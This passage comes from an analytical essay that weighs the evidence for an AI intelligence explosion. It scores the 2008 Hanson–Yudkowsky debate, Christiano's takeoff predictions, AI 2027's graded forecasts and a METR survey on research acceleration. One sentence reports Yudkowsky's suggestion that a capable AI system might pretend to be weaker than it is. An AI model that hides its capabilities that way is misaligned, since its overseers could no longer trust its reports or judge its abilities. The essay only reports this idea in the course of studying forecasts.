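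Thorstad then examines Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis, which compares Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggested that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability aren't the same thing.

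Bostrom gave more detailed reasons to expect easy improvements. For instance, an AI trained on a small database could go on to read the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that this would help, but it is a reason to expect quick progress only for a while, not progress that stays quick through several orders of magnitude.

These are good criticisms of the philosophical arguments. Deciding how much evidence to demand is harder, because it depends on how improbable the claim was to start with. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That evidence should raise a starting probability of 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and one of 20 per cent to about 71 per cent.

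The starting probability depends on the reference class. Accelerating growth looks extraordinary compared with the history of most industries, but less so compared with twelve thousand years of world output, which an accelerating curve fits fairly well until about 1960.

How much evidence is needed also depends on the version of the hypothesis. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to critics that Tom Davidson co-wrote, argues that a weak version has better arguments behind it than a strong one and would be nearly as worrying. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis* similarly treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could bring important changes in a short time.

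### Could anyone supply the evidence in advance?

Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair to the growth models, though nobody has met it yet. It would be unfair to demand observations of several orders of magnitude of growth before it happens, but some evidence can be gathered in advance. Before Fermi's nuclear pile went critical, he had good evidence that it would. Researchers can likewise measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, or how much each improvement in AI adds to research. These measurements wouldn't prove that an explosion will continue for long, but they could make the start of one seem much more or less likely.

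A theory that predicts no warning is much harder to judge by its predictions so far. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a debate in which Yudkowsky doubted Christiano's prediction that world output would double over four years before it doubled in one. Yudkowsky argued that regulators might keep useful AI systems out of the economy, and that a capable system might pretend to be weaker than it was. He also thought progress might be sudden, as it was with the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse version that destroyed a slightly smaller city.

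If Yudkowsky is right, the world will look normal until shortly before the explosion. But a normal year can't count in his favour, because people who expect no explosion would also predict a normal year. Christiano took more of a risk, since a one-year doubling with no slower doubling before it would prove him wrong.

Both men also argued from history. Christiano compared AI to the industrial revolution and to chess programs, which improved gradually. Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and the evolution of humans from an ape-like ancestor. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't trying to produce scientists, so a large ability could appear quickly once it started to matter, whereas AI companies are already looking for every useful ability they can find. This is a good reason to discount the comparison with human evolution, although it doesn't show that companies will find each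 ability gradually.

### Scoring the debate of 2008

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about many smaller matters that can now be checked against events. About fifteen years later, a reader went through the whole collection of posts and judged, on each point, which man would have been less surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | The reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
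| Was Cyc, with its hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | no | yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI or simulated human brains come first? | AI | brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | no | yes, as designs became more alike | Hanson |
| Could projects easily share better methods? | no | yes | Hanson |
| Would progress depend more on insight or on computing power? | insight | computing power and content | Hanson |
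| Would AI need what humans had already learned? | not much of it | yes | unclear |
| Would simple designs work across many subjects? | yes, by his later account | no, by Yudkowsky's account | unclear |
| How many insights were missing? | about ten, perhaps fewer | a great many small ones | leaning to Hanson |

The predictions about computing power are probably the most important. Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Hanson thought AI mostly succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. This fairly describes AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Its designers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power behind leading AI systems doubled about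 every six months.

Some commenters disagreed with the verdict. One argued that if today's research papers had been sent back to 2008, researchers would probably have made rapid progress with the computers they had, which suggests that they had been missing the ideas. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so a researcher in 2008 with only a desktop computer would have seen little of the benefit.

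Hanson has a stronger case on shared methods. He expected AI designs to become more alike, as the designs of other technologies had, and most leading systems now use transformers. An improvement to the transformer can therefore help with speech, images and text, whoever discovers it.

It is less clear that AI systems can share what they have learned. Developers often adapt a trained network to a new task, and they can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their internal numbers. Commenters objected that averaging works only for networks that shared their early training. One of them sided with Yudkowsky on this point, because laboratories usually train a new model instead of reusing what the old one learned.

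The evidence on how much AI needs human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at Go without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as a success for his view. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for narrow tools that learn quickly. The most general AI systems, however, have learned from a large share of everything people have written, which supports Hanson's view that content is important. They also show that a suitable architecture can absorb centuries of content very quickly, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

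Yudkowsky has since said that the success of simple, general systems such as GPT-3 supports him. He remembers arguing in the debate that people have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, yet can still design cars. A search of the collection for this argument found nothing. Yudkowsky did write there that an AI that could do human-level research in biology could also learn many other jobs, but this isn't a prediction that its design would be simple.

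Predictions about the number of insights are hard to score because people count insights differently. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements to GPT-3, which seems to fit Hanson's view. But Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured gain in efficiency to two changes, which seems closer to Yudkowsky's.

The reader put Hanson slightly ahead, but thought the two might be level if the Cyc prediction were given a lot of weight. This lead is doubtful because Hanson's two points for sharing both come from one prediction, that designs would become more alike. If we count it once, each man has two clear successes. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky did better because his mistakes would be easier to repair than Hanson's. One reviewer concluded that if people still disagree about who was right, the predictions may have been too vague.

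The reader also took the result as support for Hanson's rule that people should test abstractions on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky was wrong about the role of computing power, which he had worked out from his own account of evolution and the brain, while Hanson correctly predicted from economics that designs would become more alike. These two examples are some evidence for the rule, but they can't establish it.

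None of the eight questions is about a machine improving itself. Their answers affect how a feedback loop would work, since a program that needs a warehouse of chips can't undergo an intelligence explosion on a desktop computer. But either man could have answered all eight correctly and still been wrong about what happens once AI systems do the research.

### Powerful AI without self-improvement

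Yudkowsky thinks reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own predictions were. AI systems needed surprisingly little architecture to become general, and they improved quickly when developers used more computing power. They did so without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary. He concluded that AI could become very capable, and perhaps stay that way for some time, before any intelligence explosion began.

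Yudkowsky counts this for his side because he sees the debate as about how quickly AI could gain general abilities. He had defended the most interesting way Hanson might be wrong and missed a more boring one. In the conversation with Ngo, he compared himself to someone who worries about whether a company's app can cope with a million users when the company can't hire enough programmers to build it. That worry could still be correct, but it didn't decide the company's fate.

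Ngo answered that Yudkowsky's argument had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would change the situation first. With that assumption included, Ngo said, the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky accepted that he should have stated the assumption, but insisted that he had only ever expected recursion to carry AI far beyond the human level, not to bring it up to that level.

This defence is only partly convincing. The deep learning boom shows that AI can improve quickly without self-improvement, so if Yudkowsky once thought self-improvement was necessary for rapid gains, he was wrong about something that mattered to the theory. We still don't know whether recursion would take a human-level system much further, because nobody has had such a system to test. So Yudkowsky can claim some credit for expecting rapid progress, but not for explaining it.

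Christiano thinks the same events count against a sudden explosion. In 2022 he noted that AI systems were learning to write software at about the same time as they learned other skills, and in much the same way as people do. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that an AI might be vastly better at programming than at other things, because no part of the human brain evolved for it. Christiano's observation fits his own earlier argument against sudden jumps, and suggests that the feedback loop will strengthen over several years.

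One defender of Yudkowsky's view has conceded that both the defender and Yudkowsky may have confused different thresholds. The step from chimpanzees to humans made science and technology possible, but humans didn't take that step by redesigning their own brains. AI could therefore have either a sudden jump or recursive self-improvement without the other.

Christiano also expects that when AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work, and most likely about a trillion. He would be wrong if a laboratory doubled its pace of research while AI was still earning very little elsewhere. By its own account, Anthropic hadn't doubled its pace by August 2026, so this prediction hasn't been tested yet.

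### What AI 2027 got right

The most detailed forecast based on a feedback loop is *AI 2027*, which a small research group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a good record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 blog post about the years up to 2026 as a garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. He had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond but didn't write it at the time, so his earlier success doesn't cover the period in which recursion was supposed to matter most.

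*AI 2027* follows a fictional company that focuses on building AI systems to speed up its own research. During 2027 these systems take over all the coding, then the research, and by December they are much better than the best human at every intellectual task.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* explains the scenario's dates by estimating how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next, then allowing for how much faster AI systems would do the work. The last step starts from an AI that is vastly better than any human at AI research and makes progress 250 times as fast as people would. The forecast's central estimate is that people would need 95 years for this step, but its 80 per cent interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

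| Time people would need | Time at 250 times the pace |
|---|---|
| 2.4 years | 3.5 days |
| 95 years | about 4½ months |
| 1,000,000 years | 4,000 years |

In the forecast, the pace rises to 2,000 times the human rate by the end of the step, which would shorten all three durations. Even at that rate, the longest would be 500 years. The scenario uses a single date because it is written as a story, but the estimate behind that date rules out few others.

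In early 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario. The worst misses included SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

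The 65 per cent depends on how the group combined its results. Counting each of the fifteen predictions equally gives an average of 75 per cent, but seven of them were about computing power. The result for METR's time horizon is even less certain. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group published, which contained an error.

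If progress continued at 65 per cent of the original pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would shift the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. These dates assume that the scenario predicted the right events and overestimated only their pace. We can't check this from the grades for 2025, because the self-improvement loop was still too weak to affect most of what the group measured.

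By a rough calculation, if AI made research 10 per cent faster from April to December 2025, it would have added a little less than one month of progress over those nine months. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, reality fell about three months behind the scenario in the same period. The error in the ordinary trend was therefore more than three times as large as the effect of AI speeding up research. A forecaster could have done just as well by extending the existing trends, without any theory of recursion.

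### The part of the forecast that concerns recursion

One of the graded predictions, how much AI would speed up the company's software research, directly concerned the self-improvement loop. The AI Futures Project found that the real speed-up was well behind its prediction. After METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, the group decided that its starting estimate had been too high. One of the graders later wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that most of the shortfall came from this correction, not from slower growth in the speed-up.

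The group may have been roughly right about how fast the loop was strengthening but wrong about how strong it was at the start, though it acknowledges that the data are poor. In the scenario, AI also makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Anthropic's statement that its pace hadn't yet doubled is compatible with this, but also with a much smaller speed-up.

The group has changed its forecasts more because of its own modelling than because of events. In April 2025, one version of the model in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave 2027 as co-author Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could code better than the best humans. An updated version in May gave 2029. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, reports that better modelling had moved the median for a different measure, full automation of coding, by roughly three to five years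 since April. Most of that change came from modelling more accurately how AI would automate AI research.

The group deserves credit for publishing these corrections. But a change in the equations moved the date by several years, more than the new evidence did, so we can't say the theory of recursion has established the date.

Other forecasts have been both too high and too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey designed partly to track what it calls an "AI 2027 worldview". According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a forecaster at METR judges that predictions about software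 engineering from January 2026 were already "much too conservative" a month later.

Faster progress than expected might be a sign of recursion, but it might also come from higher spending or an overly cautious forecast. Observers disagree in a similar way about the growing use of AI in research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, found that some saw it as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. To decide between these views, researchers would need to predict how much faster progress will be with AI assistance than with the same staff and chips but no AI, and none of these forecasts did so.

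### A threefold acceleration before 2029

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) comes closer to addressing recursive self-improvement. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR questioned eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have exceptional records of predicting world events.

The main question was whether AI would make as much progress in some two-year period starting by January 2027 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent.

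METR measured progress by *effective compute*, which counts both added computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much to do the same job, effective compute has risen fourfold. A company could therefore make effective compute grow faster just by spending more. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and expected any surge to come mainly from improvements made after a model's initial training. This makes the question a better test of recursion than it first appears, although extra spending could still affect the result.

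METR also asked how certain discoveries would change the forecasts. If AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 per cent, while the experts' would barely move, to 20.5 per cent. This would remove most of the disagreement between the two groups, but both would still think a threefold acceleration unlikely. Success on day-long research tasks would make little difference, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

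The experts reacted much more strongly to another possibility, that a panel of specialists would agree that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, they thought the acceleration would be more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained far more doubtful. Even if progress became three or ten times faster, the superforecasters thought it much less likely than the experts did that the world's energy use would double or halve within a year.

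The medians are fragile because there were only eighteen participants, and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have understood the question differently from METR. The outcome will be only weak evidence of which group was better at forecasting. The superforecasters gave the acceleration an 8 per cent chance and the experts gave it 20 per cent, so the evidence will favour the experts by 2.5 to 1 if it happens and the superforecasters by 1.15 to 1 if it doesn't.
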